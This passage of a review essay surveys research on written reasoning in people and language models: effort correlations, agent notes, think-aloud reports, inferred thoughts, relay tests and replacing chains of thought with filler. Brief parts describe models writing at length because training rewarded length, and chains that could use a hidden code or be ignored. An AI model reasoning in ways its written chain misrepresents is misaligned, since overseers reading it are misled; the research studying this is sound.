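A model could learn to write more about problems that look difficult without doing any more useful work. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to make this less likely by using questions whose difficulty is hard to judge from their form. He gave 120 people and several models short stories with the middle missing and two possible explanations of what had happened. In one of the 160 items, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation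 is that his phone rang during a performance.

After Arthur removed the effect of text length, which strongly affects how long people take, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, still had a correlation of 0.20, and its difference from DeepSeek-R1 (0.33) was not statistically significant. Individual runs were noisy, and averaging 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B with some randomness in token choice raised its correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. Arthur could not rule out that the models had seen some of the stories in training.

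According to Hu and Wang, Vankov and colleagues dispute what such correlations mean. They changed the "reasoning effort" setting of GPT-OSS-120B and found that it hardly affected accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found long traces for problems as simple as 2 + 2, and concluded that models may have learned to be wordy instead of adjusting their effort to the problem.

Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models at three effort settings, and the correlations with human response times stayed almost the same. But the setting barely changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic and had only a modest effect elsewhere, so the stable correlations are weak evidence about the effect of length. Hu and Wang think the setting caps length, while training determines how much a model writes about each problem. In related work they cite, smaller models trained to imitate a reasoning model's traces still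 wrote at length, but their average correlation with people was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the original models.

People took significantly longer on sums with a carry when the numbers were written in digits, but not when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote significantly more tokens for sums with a carry when the numbers were in digits, at all three settings. This is stronger evidence against the idea that the model simply writes more whenever a problem looks long.

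Even if people and models find the same problems hard, they may respond differently to the difficulty. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed data from the MIT study, including more than 4,000 human attempts at 400 coloured-grid puzzles. Across puzzles, human times correlated only weakly with the token counts of five reasoning models, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. When Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about a quarter longer than their failed ones, whereas the models used about a quarter more tokens when they failed.

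Some people apparently gave up early, and others failed after a lot of work. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. Among traces of similar length, the models' failed traces on these puzzles contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than their successful ones.

Wang explains the difference by the value of continuing. If sₜ is the state of the work after t steps and V(sₜ) is the value of stopping there with the best answer so far, the value of one more step is

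E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) | sₜ] − κ,

where E is the expected value and κ is the cost of the step. It is worth continuing as long as the result is positive. For a person, κ includes time and tiredness. A model may continue because its training made further search look promising, or because it rewarded long responses for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The data don't show which explanation is right.

The figures also call for caution because each model tried each puzzle only once, so they compare different models on the same puzzle, not repeated attempts by one model. The human data don't identify the participants, so we can't rule out that people who persist are simply better at the puzzles. When Wang analysed people and models separately on a relational reasoning task, successful attempts were longer in both groups, though each model made only five to eight errors.

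None of these studies directly measures the amount of thinking. Response times include silent thought, but token counts don't measure how much work the model did in each pass.

### Agents that keep notes

Agents can work on a task for hours, and the output of their commands soon fills the context. One remedy is for the software to prompt the model for a summary of its work when the context is nearly full, then replace most of the earlier text with it. The developer sets the timing and the instructions for the summary, and the model decides what to include.

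Developers can also let an agent keep notes in files. The model issues one command to save a note and another to read it later. It can decide what to save and when, although its instructions often require it to record certain things, such as progress on a list of tasks.

A file is more like paper than a scratchpad is. The agent can delete a line, replace 272 with 282, or read only part of the file. Like a person with a notebook, it can also fail to look up something it has written. But whatever it reads enters the context as new tokens, so changing the file later doesn't change the copy already there.

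A person who summarises her work remembers some of what she leaves out, though the offloading experiments show that she remembers less than she otherwise would. An agent loses everything it leaves out, such as the exact wording of an error message or the reason it abandoned an earlier approach, unless the software has saved it elsewhere. The theorems about summarised chain of thought avoid this problem because their summaries contain everything the later steps need, but an agent has to write its summary before it is clear which details it will need.

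A simple rule for what to keep can work as well as careful summaries. In *The Complexity Trap* (2025), Lindenbauer and colleagues compared the two in agents that fix software bugs. One version of the agent summarised its older work, while the other kept its reasoning and commands but replaced old command output with a short placeholder. Placeholders roughly halved the cost compared with keeping everything, and agents using them solved about as many problems as agents using summaries, sometimes slightly more. With the model Qwen3-Coder 480B, the agent solved 54.8% of the problems with placeholders and 53.8% with its full history.

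A programming agent can usually reopen a file or rerun a command, so losing old output may not matter much. It might matter more when the agent can't easily repeat the work, such as a long interview with a customer.

Note files may help more when an agent has to combine many findings. In 2025, Anthropic reported an internal test on complex search tasks. Automatically removing old command results improved performance by 29%, and adding note files raised the improvement to 39%, so most of the gain came from removing text. This is weaker evidence than an independent test, because Anthropic ran the test itself and sells both features.

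## What written reasoning leaves out

Suppose the person hands in her page for 47 × 86. Her teacher can see that she replaced 272 with 282, but not how she noticed the mistake. Another kind of record might have captured that, though it would have left out other things. The table shows what four kinds of written trace might contain.

| Written trace | What it might contain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
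| Finished text | 47 × 86 = 4042 | The partial results, the mistake and the check |
| Working notes | 272 (crossed out), 282, 3760, 4042 | The carry, the comparison with 300, the timing |
| Keystroke record | 2, 7, 2, a four-second pause, three deletions, 2, 8, 2 | What she thought during the pause |
| Think-aloud transcript | "272. Hm, too small. Fifty sixes are 300, take away 18, 282." | Steps she did automatically, such as 7 × 6 = 42 |

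Writers leave the most out of finished texts, usually on purpose, because their readers want the result and the argument for it. In a 1963 talk called *Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar complained that the standard layout of a scientific paper misrepresents the thinking behind it. The observations come first and the interpretation last, as if the scientists had gathered facts without expecting anything. In Medawar's view, they start with a hypothesis, which determines what they choose to observe.

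The philosopher Imre Lakatos made a similar complaint about mathematics in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue in which a class tries to prove that V − E + F = 2 for solids with flat faces, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. The class has to decide whether the formula is false, the hollow cube isn't a proper solid, or the proof relies on an assumption nobody had noticed. A textbook can begin with a definition that excludes hollow solids, and its readers may never find out why the definition is there.

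Working notes are closer to the search for a solution, because the writer uses them to carry it out. When the historian Charles Weiner described the physicist Richard Feynman's notes as a record of his day-to-day work, Feynman objected that he had done the work on the paper. Such notes still have gaps, since a person needs to write down only what helps with the next step.

Software can record every key a writer presses and when, as in the CoAuthor data that Diab used. The record includes text the writer later deleted and shows where she paused. But it doesn't show what she did during a four-second pause, when she could have been checking a number or looking out of the window.

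Only a think-aloud transcript is meant to capture thoughts that the person never wrote down. Its reliability depends on how well people can report their own thinking.

### What people can report

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how well people can report what influences their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected experiments in which people were wrong about this. In one, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

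In an experiment by Norman Maier, participants had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart to hold both at once. One solution is to attach a weight to a cord and swing it. Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and many people who had been stuck then solved the problem within a minute. When he asked how they had got the idea, most of them didn't mention the hint. One participant, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees.

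Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on what researchers ask for and when. They held that people can report the information that passes through their working memory while they solve a problem. Saying it aloud as it comes may slow them down but changes their reasoning very little.

Asking people to explain themselves is riskier, because they may work out a reason they never had in mind, and explaining while they work may change how they solve the problem. Steps that have become automatic with practice are also hard to report, because their intermediate results no longer pass through working memory.

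The two positions are largely compatible. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is mostly about the causes of judgements and ideas, and they accepted that people know what they are attending to, feeling or planning. Ericsson and Simon's claim is about what a person has in mind at the time. Someone thinking aloud in Maier's room might have said "I could swing it". That would have been accurate, but it would have left out where the idea came from, because she didn't know.

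A transcript of the multiplication is therefore reliable on "300" and "take away 18", since the person had those numbers in mind when she said them. It is less reliable on why 272 looked too small. If her teacher asks the next day, she may say she compared it with 300, but perhaps the number just looked odd and she made the comparison afterwards.

### People and models thinking aloud

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, asked volunteers to think aloud while they solved problems that needed no specialist knowledge. Of the 30 problems, ten were word problems with a definite answer, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended cases with competing interests. The final set has 1,346 transcripts from 236 people, with a median length of 326 words. The researchers also gave each problem once to 15 language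 models, whose reasoning had a median length of 475 words.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then searched every text for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or working backwards from a goal. It scored each element 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. Longer texts contain more of almost everything, so the researchers adjusted the scores for length.

Every element that people used also appeared in the models' texts, and 25 of the 28 were more common in the models' texts than in people's. The models scored 67% higher for putting steps in sequence, while people scored higher for awareness of the situation and of their own abilities and limits. In one problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts. The person in the published example used 285 words and described why slow replies hurt. Olmo-3-7B, a small model, used 744 words and discussed "the user's"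 situation from the outside.

People and models differed most clearly when they got something wrong. A person's failed attempt often sounds confused, while a model's can read as smoothly as a successful one. People's transcripts scored 1.81 for logical coherence when the answer was good and 1.02 when it was poor, but for the models the difference was only 0.18.

Managing and monitoring their thinking also took up more of people's failed attempts (25%) than of their successful ones (17%). Some people said they weren't good at this type of problem. The share of text devoted to checking steps was 71% lower in the models' failed attempts than in their successful ones.

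Models also checked their work much less when a problem had no definite answer. Their verification score fell by 0.76 from the word problems to the open-ended cases, compared with 0.16 for people. Li and colleagues think this fits with how models learn to check their work, largely by training on problems whose answers a program can verify.

Some of these differences may come from comparing speech with text. Li and colleagues cite Ericsson and Simon's point about practised steps and accept that the transcripts could understate what people did. Such understatement would help explain why most elements were more common in the models' texts, though not why people scored higher on self-awareness.

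The judgements of good and poor answers are also indirect. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with a reference. For questions with no fixed answer, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference, and an answer counted as poor if GPT-4.1 rated it below Claude's. If GPT-4.1 rates orderly-sounding answers more highly, it may have exaggerated the link between coherence and success in people.

Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, tested whether a model can produce more human-like thoughts on request. They used recordings of ten students who thought aloud while calculating chemical quantities with tutoring software. The data contain 630 remarks, each followed by a step that the software marked right or wrong. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice student and supply the next remark. They gave it either the student's previous remark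 alone or that remark along with the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

The model often wrote out a complete solution. When a student had said only "Two atoms", it set out the whole problem with formulas and worked through several steps. It did much the same when a student had just decided to ask for a second hint.

To measure the difference, Borchers and colleagues converted each remark into a vector that represents its meaning and compared the vectors, with 1 as the closest match. Giving the model more information about the student only slightly raised the similarity between its remarks and what the students really said next, from 0.16 to 0.19. The model's remarks were also more coherent than the students', meaning closer to what had come before, and the extra information widened that gap from 0.22 to 0.44.

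GPT-4.1 was also overconfident about the students. They got about 36% of the steps right, but its average estimate of their chances was 69% with little context and 83% with more. It was closer when it could answer only right or wrong, predicting success on 42% of the steps with little context and 56% with more. It was not very good at telling which steps would go wrong in either format.

The low similarity scores would mean more with a human comparison, since two students might also say different things at the same point. A long remark that restates the problem will resemble the context. The study covers one subject and ten students. It shows what the model does by default, because the prompt didn't describe how novices talk. WizardLM-2-7B, a small open model, gave similar results.

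Borchers and colleagues suggest several causes, which they did not test separately. Models learn largely from polished expert solutions, and they don't have the limited working memory and attention that make people stop partway or lose track of their reasoning. They also don't feel the frustration and self-doubt that novices often express, and their understanding of the subject doesn't develop as they work through a problem.

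### Paying people to write down their thoughts

If ordinary texts leave out the thinking, researchers could collect new ones that include it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), which works on the risks of advanced AI, tried this with its Visible Thoughts Project. It wanted to find out whether models become easier to understand when they learn to write visible thoughts before their output. An operator could then read the thoughts, change them, and see whether the output changed as expected.

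The project used text adventure games, in which a player types an action and a narrator, called the dungeon master, describes what happens. Writers were to play the narrator and write down their thoughts before each passage. MIRI required the thoughts to help produce the story rather than explain it afterwards, which is close to Ericsson and Simon's distinction.

In its sample story, the player and a student named Lior hear a shout at a magical academy. The thoughts record that Lior recognises the voice of Morven, a fire mage, but doesn't know that Morven is attacking a zombie. In the story itself, Lior only says who it sounds like and hopes nobody sets the academy on fire.

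MIRI wanted about 250 words of thoughts for every 50 words of story. A 1,000-step story would be roughly 300,000 words long and take a skilled author two months, so one author would need about 20 years to write the hundred or so stories MIRI thought necessary. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories and $1 million for a further hundred.

The project ended in 2024. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that MIRI had neither built the dataset nor found someone who could run the project without much supervision, as it had hoped. The field had also changed, so data that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be worth having. Without the dataset, the project never tested its hypothesis.

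Even a complete dataset might not have recorded how the authors normally think. An author who must write 250 words of thoughts for each short passage will probably think of things she otherwise wouldn't have. That needn't have mattered for MIRI's purpose, as long as the thoughts shaped the story.

### Writing out the search

A textbook solution to a hard problem shows the steps that worked, but not the search that led to them. A model that learns from such solutions gets few examples of trying an approach, finding that it fails and going back. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, propose to fill this gap with Meta Chain-of-Thought (Meta-CoT), which extends an ordinary chain of thought with the reasoning needed to arrive at it.

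Some researchers plan to have a search algorithm work on problems and write out its path as one continuous text. A model first learns to imitate these texts, then improves through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. The researchers also report that leading models already behave in ways consistent with searching inside their context.

The earlier experiments with SAT and Sudoku also used training texts from search procedures. Such a text can record the algorithm's search completely and accurately, but it doesn't show how a textbook author found a solution.

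### Inferring thoughts from finished texts

A third approach is to take existing human texts and have a model guess what the author was thinking. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a text X as the product of thoughts Z that nobody recorded:

p(Z, X) = p(Z) · p(X | Z)

p(Z) is the probability of having the thoughts Z, and p(X | Z) is the probability of writing the text X given those thoughts. Because the data doesn't include Z, the method also needs q(Z | X), a way to guess the thoughts from the text.

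The procedure has four steps.

1. A program splits each document into chunks of about eight sentences.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, receives each chunk along with the three before it. It writes down the background knowledge and the reasoning that the chunk leaves out.
3. The program flips a coin to decide whether to put these thoughts before or after the chunk, and marks them off from the original text.
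4. Another model learns to predict every token of the result. When the thoughts come first, it learns to think and then write. When they come last, it learns to guess the thoughts behind a text.

Ruan and colleagues trained every version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, for the same 8 billion tokens. The documents were 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. The table shows per cent accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems.

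| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated | 5.74 | 5.76 |
| 8 billion tokens of different pages | 11.18 | 13.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases of the pages | 11.06 | 12.43 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps added | 19.36 | 21.08 |
| The original pages with inferred thoughts | 25.38 | 33.59 |

GPT-4o-mini is far more capable than TinyLlama, so some of the gain must come from its broader knowledge. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, and those helped less. When the researchers left the thoughts unmarked and mixed them with unrelated chunks of text, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 20.17%, which suggests that keeping each thought with the text it is supposed to explain is important.

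They then reduced TinyLlama's dependence on its teacher. It learned from a small set of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts and afterwards generated its own. For each chunk it produced four candidates, and the program gave each one the weight

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

and drew one at random in proportion to these weights. A thought gets a high weight if it is simple and makes the text likely. The division lowers the weight of thoughts that the model would guess very readily anyway. A model trained on the chosen thoughts then generated the next set.

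Accuracy on MATH rose for three rounds. When the models had only a few worked examples, their accuracy on GSM8K declined over the rounds, though it stayed above that of models trained on the raw pages. The decline disappeared once the models had extra training on the task.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, wanted thoughts that sound more like a person at work. They took 150,000 short scientific and mathematical texts and 150,000 passages from American court opinions, and had the chat version of Google's Gemma2-9B write what an expert might have been thinking behind each one. These thoughts included expressions such as "Hmm" and "Aha!", half-remembered rules, decisions and checks. They placed the thoughts before each text and trained the base Gemma2-9B on the combined texts.

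On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, the original model scored 65.8%. Further training raised the score to 67.3% with the scientific texts alone and 69.1% with the thoughts included. With the legal texts, the scores were 66.7% without the thoughts and 68.1% with them. Training with the thoughts about law also raised the score on science questions from 64.0% to 68.3%, compared with 66.2% for the legal texts alone.

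The thoughts made the training texts more than twice as long, but the advantage remained when Ishibashi and colleagues compared models at the same number of training tokens. The advantage was largest, about 8 points, on the questions that GPT-4o had rated hardest. Since MMLU mainly tests knowledge, this larger gain on hard questions is better evidence of improved reasoning than the overall score is. The chat version of the model may also have passed on skills that the ordinary version lacked.

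### Different thoughts behind the same text

These scores show that the inferred thoughts are useful for training, but not that they match what the authors were thinking. Suppose the text is "47 × 6 = 282" and there are two candidates for the thought behind it. In Z₁, the person multiplied digit by digit and carried the 4. In Z₂, she worked out 50 × 6 and subtracted 18. By Bayes' rule, the relative probability of the two after reading the text is

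p(Z₁ | X) / p(Z₂ | X) = [p(Z₁) / p(Z₂)] · [p(X | Z₁) / p(X | Z₂)]

Both methods give 282, so the last ratio is about 1 and the text doesn't help distinguish them. If the model assigns carrying nine times the probability of subtracting before reading the line, the odds are still about nine to one afterward.

In this case the person didn't use the more likely method, because they got 282 by subtracting. The more likely guess would still be a good thought to train on, since it is correct and makes the text predictable.

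The same applies to the weights that Ruan and colleagues use to choose among candidates. Drawing more candidates brings the choice closer to the model's own p(Z | X), and it also improved accuracy in their experiments. But p(Z | X) depends on the model's assumptions about which thoughts are common, and in their experiments those assumptions initially came from GPT-4o-mini. More computing power can't correct the assumptions if the text is equally likely whether they are right or wrong.

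The more working a text shows, the fewer methods the writer could have used. If the page also contained "300 − 18", the model could rule out that the writer had carried digits. Writers usually remove such clues from finished texts, so the original thinking is hardest to recover from those.

An example from Ishibashi and colleagues shows how much a model may have to invent. An American court explains that it will remove commercial details from a published decision because all three parties want this and competitors could otherwise learn how the companies bid for contracts. In the invented thoughts, the judge looks for a justification, rejects one as too generic, and then thinks of the harm to competition. But the judge could just as easily have taken that reason from the parties' request.

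The second example is a lemma in algebra whose one-line proof is that the result is immediate from the definitions. The researchers had set out to include hesitation and checking in the invented thoughts, and the thoughts for this lemma include a moment of doubt about whether the result follows. An experienced mathematician may have had no such doubt, and the lemma contains no sign of any.

Researchers could test this directly by recording people thinking aloud as they write, giving a model only the finished texts, and comparing its guesses about the writers' thoughts with the recordings. Transcripts like those of Li and colleagues could be a starting point, although they would confirm only the thoughts that people said aloud. The weak match between GPT-4.1's remarks and those of real students suggests that such guesses could be very inaccurate, but the model in that study had to predict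 a student's next remark, which is a different task from explaining a finished text.

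## Testing whether the written steps carry the reasoning

Even a perfect record of the person's thoughts wouldn't show how much she relied on what she wrote. Two tests can help show this, both for people and for models.

In the first test, a new reader gets the notes and tries to continue the work. If the person multiplying 47 × 86 leaves just after writing 282, a colleague who knows long multiplication can probably finish from her page. To test a model, researchers give the tokens it has written so far to another model.

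In the second test, somebody alters the notes and checks whether the result changes. Suppose they change the 282 back to 272 while the person is out of the room. If she then gets 4032, she used the number on the page. If she still gets 4042, she either noticed the change or remembered the right value.

Notes can pass one test and fail the other. Someone may write a page that a stranger could follow and never look at it again, or may depend on scribbles that nobody else can follow.

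### A programming relay

The research organisation Ought ran the first test on programmers between September and November 2018. It wanted to know whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into pieces that someone can work on without understanding the whole.

Its 103 volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a short program. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. The next player, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over both. A relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

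The volunteers started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five players. They solved four in 48 hours of work. Ought thought one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relays averaged 72 minutes, so lack of time probably doesn't fully explain the low success rate, although some problems got far more time than others.

The 41 players in the longest chain had to count numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program recorded which digits had already appeared, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as absent. The bug was still there when the last player finished. Ought thinks it probably contributed to the failure, and that ten minutes was too short to find it in such complicated code. Each player could continue from the code despite the bug, so being able to continue doesn't guarantee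 that the earlier work is right.

A clear next step helped participants most. One remembered a problem that needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which he could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Other problems came with a ten-page document and no suggestion of what to do next, and he sometimes spent his whole turn reading.

Players also began to label their notes, using square brackets and strikethrough to show later players what they should read and what they could ignore, much as the person crossed out 272. On some problems, players used their turns to tidy the document and write out the next steps.

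These players were new to the game, and Ought expected that practice might improve their strategies. Ought also didn't rigorously compare them with people working alone, so it concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient. It couldn't tell whether the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software caused the apparent inefficiency.

### Models that continue each other's work

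Developers now build similar relays out of language models. *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) describes one in which a model that can't finish must write a handoff with three parts: a summary of its work and conclusions so far, the current working state, and one concrete next action. The handoff must specify what to inspect or compute and why that could change or confirm the answer. If it also includes excerpts from recent work, it comes with instructions for the next model to verify anything important in them. This format includes much of what the programmers had found useful.

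Unlike a handoff note, an ordinary chain of thought isn't written for a reader, so it is less obvious that another model could use it. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) cut one model's solution to a mathematics problem partway through and gave the beginning to a second model, from the same family or a different one. The cut points depended on how much of the solution's total log-probability had accumulated, so a stretch of predictable text counted for less than an uncertain step of the same length.

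*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) found across three benchmarks that complete traces often work for other models too. But a complete trace may contain the answer. Any model that receives the line for 47 × 86 can copy the 4042 at the end, which doesn't show whether it could use the 282. The study therefore also gave models progressively longer beginnings of each trace. In one version the second model had to answer immediately, and in another it could continue reasoning first. The beginnings sometimes helped by supplying the answer and sometimes by giving the second model something to build on.

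Traces can also transfer between languages. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) swapped traces between versions of the same school word problems in different languages. Traces from languages with little training text lowered accuracy on questions in languages with plenty of it. The opposite swap could raise accuracy. The model's weights stayed the same, so the changes in accuracy came from the quality of the written work. Cutting out the beginning or middle of a trace generally had a smaller effect, perhaps because the answer tends to come at the end.

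### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a person's memory can be partly outside the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he reads in the notebook that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of his memory partly because he trusts it without checking, as other people trust their memories.

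If somebody changed the entry to 43rd Street, Otto would go there, because he has no other record to contradict it. An unnoticed change therefore shows which record a person relies on. Dupre and Ball distinguish notes that substitute for memory, like Otto's, from notes that duplicate it. Someone who also remembers the address might notice the change.

Risko, Kelly and colleagues, in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (2019), altered the notes of people with ordinary memories. In the first experiment, 72 students listened to lists of about 20 unrelated words, one word every four seconds, and typed them into a file. After each list, the screen went dark for 30 seconds while they counted backwards by sevens. They could then use the file to write down the words they had heard. The file was left unaltered for the first three lists, which gave them reason to trust it.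 On the fourth, a researcher secretly added a word during the counting.

Every student wrote down the added word, but not all of them believed it. Copying a word carried no penalty, and 19 students gave the added word a confidence of 0%. Average confidence in it was 79% when it was in the middle of the list and 46% when it came first, compared with 89% for the real words. The researchers then told students that they might have added a word and asked them to identify it. Only 28% did so when it was in the middle and 53% when it came first, compared with about 5% expected from guessing.

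Later experiments included a surprise memory test without the file. The table shows how often students said that a word had been on the last list.

| Word | Second experiment (40 students) | Third experiment (120 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Really on the last list | 66% | 70% |
| Added by the researcher | 60% | 48% |
| From the third list | 40% | 35% |
| From the first list | 16% | 18% |
| New | 2.5% | 4% |

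Many students therefore remembered the added word themselves. In the third experiment, 78% also accepted it while they had the file, compared with 98% for real words. Those who accepted it in the middle of the list took about 1.6 seconds to respond, up from 1.1 seconds for a real word in the same position. They may have sensed something odd without concluding that anyone had changed the file.

In *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021) found that students accepted words added to their lists less often if the researchers had told them about an earlier insertion, or had warned them before they typed the list that they wouldn't have it later. The warning gave them a reason to memorise the words, so their notes duplicated their memory.

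A list of unrelated words is easy to change without the reader noticing, because no word follows from the others. Changes to a calculation are easier to catch because its steps can be checked. Someone who has forgotten that she wrote 282 for 47 × 6 can still find that 272 is too small, if she thinks to check.

### Replacing a chain with filler

Changing a model's notes is simpler than changing a person's, because researchers can edit any token before the next forward pass. In *Ceiling of a Task* (September 2026), He, Fan and colleagues let models finish their chains of thought, then replaced the chains with meaningless tokens and made the models answer at once. Their main task comes from algebra.

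Five cups stand in a row, labelled A to E. One move rotates the first three cups by one place, so A B C D E becomes C A B D E. A second move does the same to the last three cups. Making the first move and then the second gives C A E B D, while the opposite order gives E A B C D. Combining these moves can produce 60 different rearrangements, a collection mathematicians call A₅.

The word problem for A₅ is to find the combined effect of a list of rearrangements, which mathematicians call a "word". A person can solve it by moving real cups or by writing down the order of the cups after every move.

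He and colleagues compared A₅ with two other collections of 60 moves. In the first, Z₆₀, each move turns a clock hand by some number of minutes. Moves of 25, 40 and 10 minutes leave the hand at 15 past whatever order they come in, so a network can add them up in parallel. In the second, A₄ × Z₅, order matters, but the structure still allows a short parallel solution.

Without the chain, the model has to produce the answer in a single pass, which allows only a fixed number of consecutive steps. Its accuracy can't exceed that of the best computation with such a limit, a bound that He and colleagues call the task's ceiling. For long enough lists, the ceiling for A₅ is almost exactly the guessing rate of 1 in 60, or 1.7%, assuming the problem lies outside TC⁰. For both control groups, the ceiling is 100%.

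Results from small transformers fitted the theory. He and colleagues trained four-layer models to write the running result after every move, and the models solved every A₅ list they were tested on, up to 128 moves. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced these written steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, no better than chance. Models also trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer scored 71% to 80% with their written steps and no better than chance without them.

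Models that wrote only every second result, or fewer, stayed at chance. This was probably a failure of training. Four-layer models trained to predict every running result without writing a chain followed about 30 moves in a single pass, so the architecture should be able to combine two.

The theorem also doesn't require the chain to mean what it appears to mean. A model could use a fixed code that replaces the name of each row of cups with the name of a different row. It would need that chain just as much, but anyone who read it literally would get the wrong row at every step.

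### When a shortcut exists but the model doesn't use it

He and colleagues then wrote the problem in words and gave it to Qwen3, a family of open reasoning models. An object starts in one of 60 named orientations, such as "Upright-North". The prompt lists the rotations to apply and shows what each one does to every orientation, and the model must name the final orientation. The control groups use the same names and wording but different tables. These are the scores of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, on 200 problems of each kind.

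| Group | 4 rotations, own chain | 4 rotations, filler | 8 rotations, own chain | 8 rotations, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₅ | 62% | 1% | 29% | 1% |
| Z₆₀ | 60% | 1% | 14% | 1% |
| A₄ × Z₅ | 65% | 3% | 24% | 1% |

Filler did as much harm on the two control groups as it did on A₅, although the researchers had expected almost no harm on the control groups. The models seem to have worked through all three problems one rotation at a time, without using the parallel solutions that theory permits for the control groups.

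The theorem sets an upper limit on accuracy without a chain, but a trained model can fall far below it. The same is probably true of the short A₅ problems. A two-layer model trained by He and colleagues followed about eight moves in one pass, so four rotations may not need a chain. Qwen3's drop shows that these models depend on their chains for this task, but not that every transformer would.

Counting marked items in a text gave a similar result. With filler, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 99% to 97% on the shortest version but from 97% to 17% on the longest, even though counting doesn't require a long series of dependent steps.

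### Shuffled and shortened chains

He and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Replacing the written steps with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points, leaving between 13% and 33% of the answers correct. With filler, the largest model still answered the most problems correctly, presumably because it can solve more of them in a single pass.

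Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain lowered scores by at most 4.5 points on any benchmark. The model probably finds the sentence that states the answer and copies it, since shuffling would likely do more harm if the model worked through the argument again. When the researchers kept only the first part of each chain on the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B's accuracy closely followed how often that part already contained the correct answer.

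| Part of the chain kept | Answer already in it | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 68.3% | 60.0% |

These tests came after the model had finished reasoning, so they show how it uses a chain to state an answer, but not which earlier steps it used to write the later ones. Testing that would mean changing a step in the middle and letting the model continue. Suppose the model has just written 282, and this is changed to 272. If the model goes on to write 4032, it used the altered number. A final 4042 would be harder to interpret, because the model could have corrected the error or worked out the product without relying on that step.

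Accurate steps in the context can have no effect on the answer. For example, the small model in *The Last Word Often Wins* gave the wrong number from an altered final line.

A model may also ignore everything in its chain. He and colleagues found this in three of 22 versions of Qwen3 after reinforcement learning. One, trained with random rewards, scored 32.5% whether it had its own chain, filler or no chain. None of the three ever wrote the correct answer in its chain, so the chains they ignored were not accurate.

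A drop in accuracy can be misleading too. He and colleagues built two transformers that write identical chains for A₅, with the running results first and then many copies of the answer. One answers with whichever arrangement occurs most often, so shuffling the chain doesn't affect it. The other first checks that the chain is in its normal order and otherwise gives a fixed answer, so shuffling reduces its accuracy to chance. The answer is just as easy to find in both shuffled chains, so the second model fails because of how it uses the text.

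He and colleagues regard a drop in performance after shuffling or rewording the chain as evidence about the model that reads it. Only replacing the chain with something unrelated can show that its content mattered.

### Training on the wrong traces

Researchers can also corrupt the steps before training. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) used mazes, where a program can check every step. One experiment compared a model trained on 50,000 mazes, each with a written search followed by the correct path, with a model trained on the mazes and paths alone.

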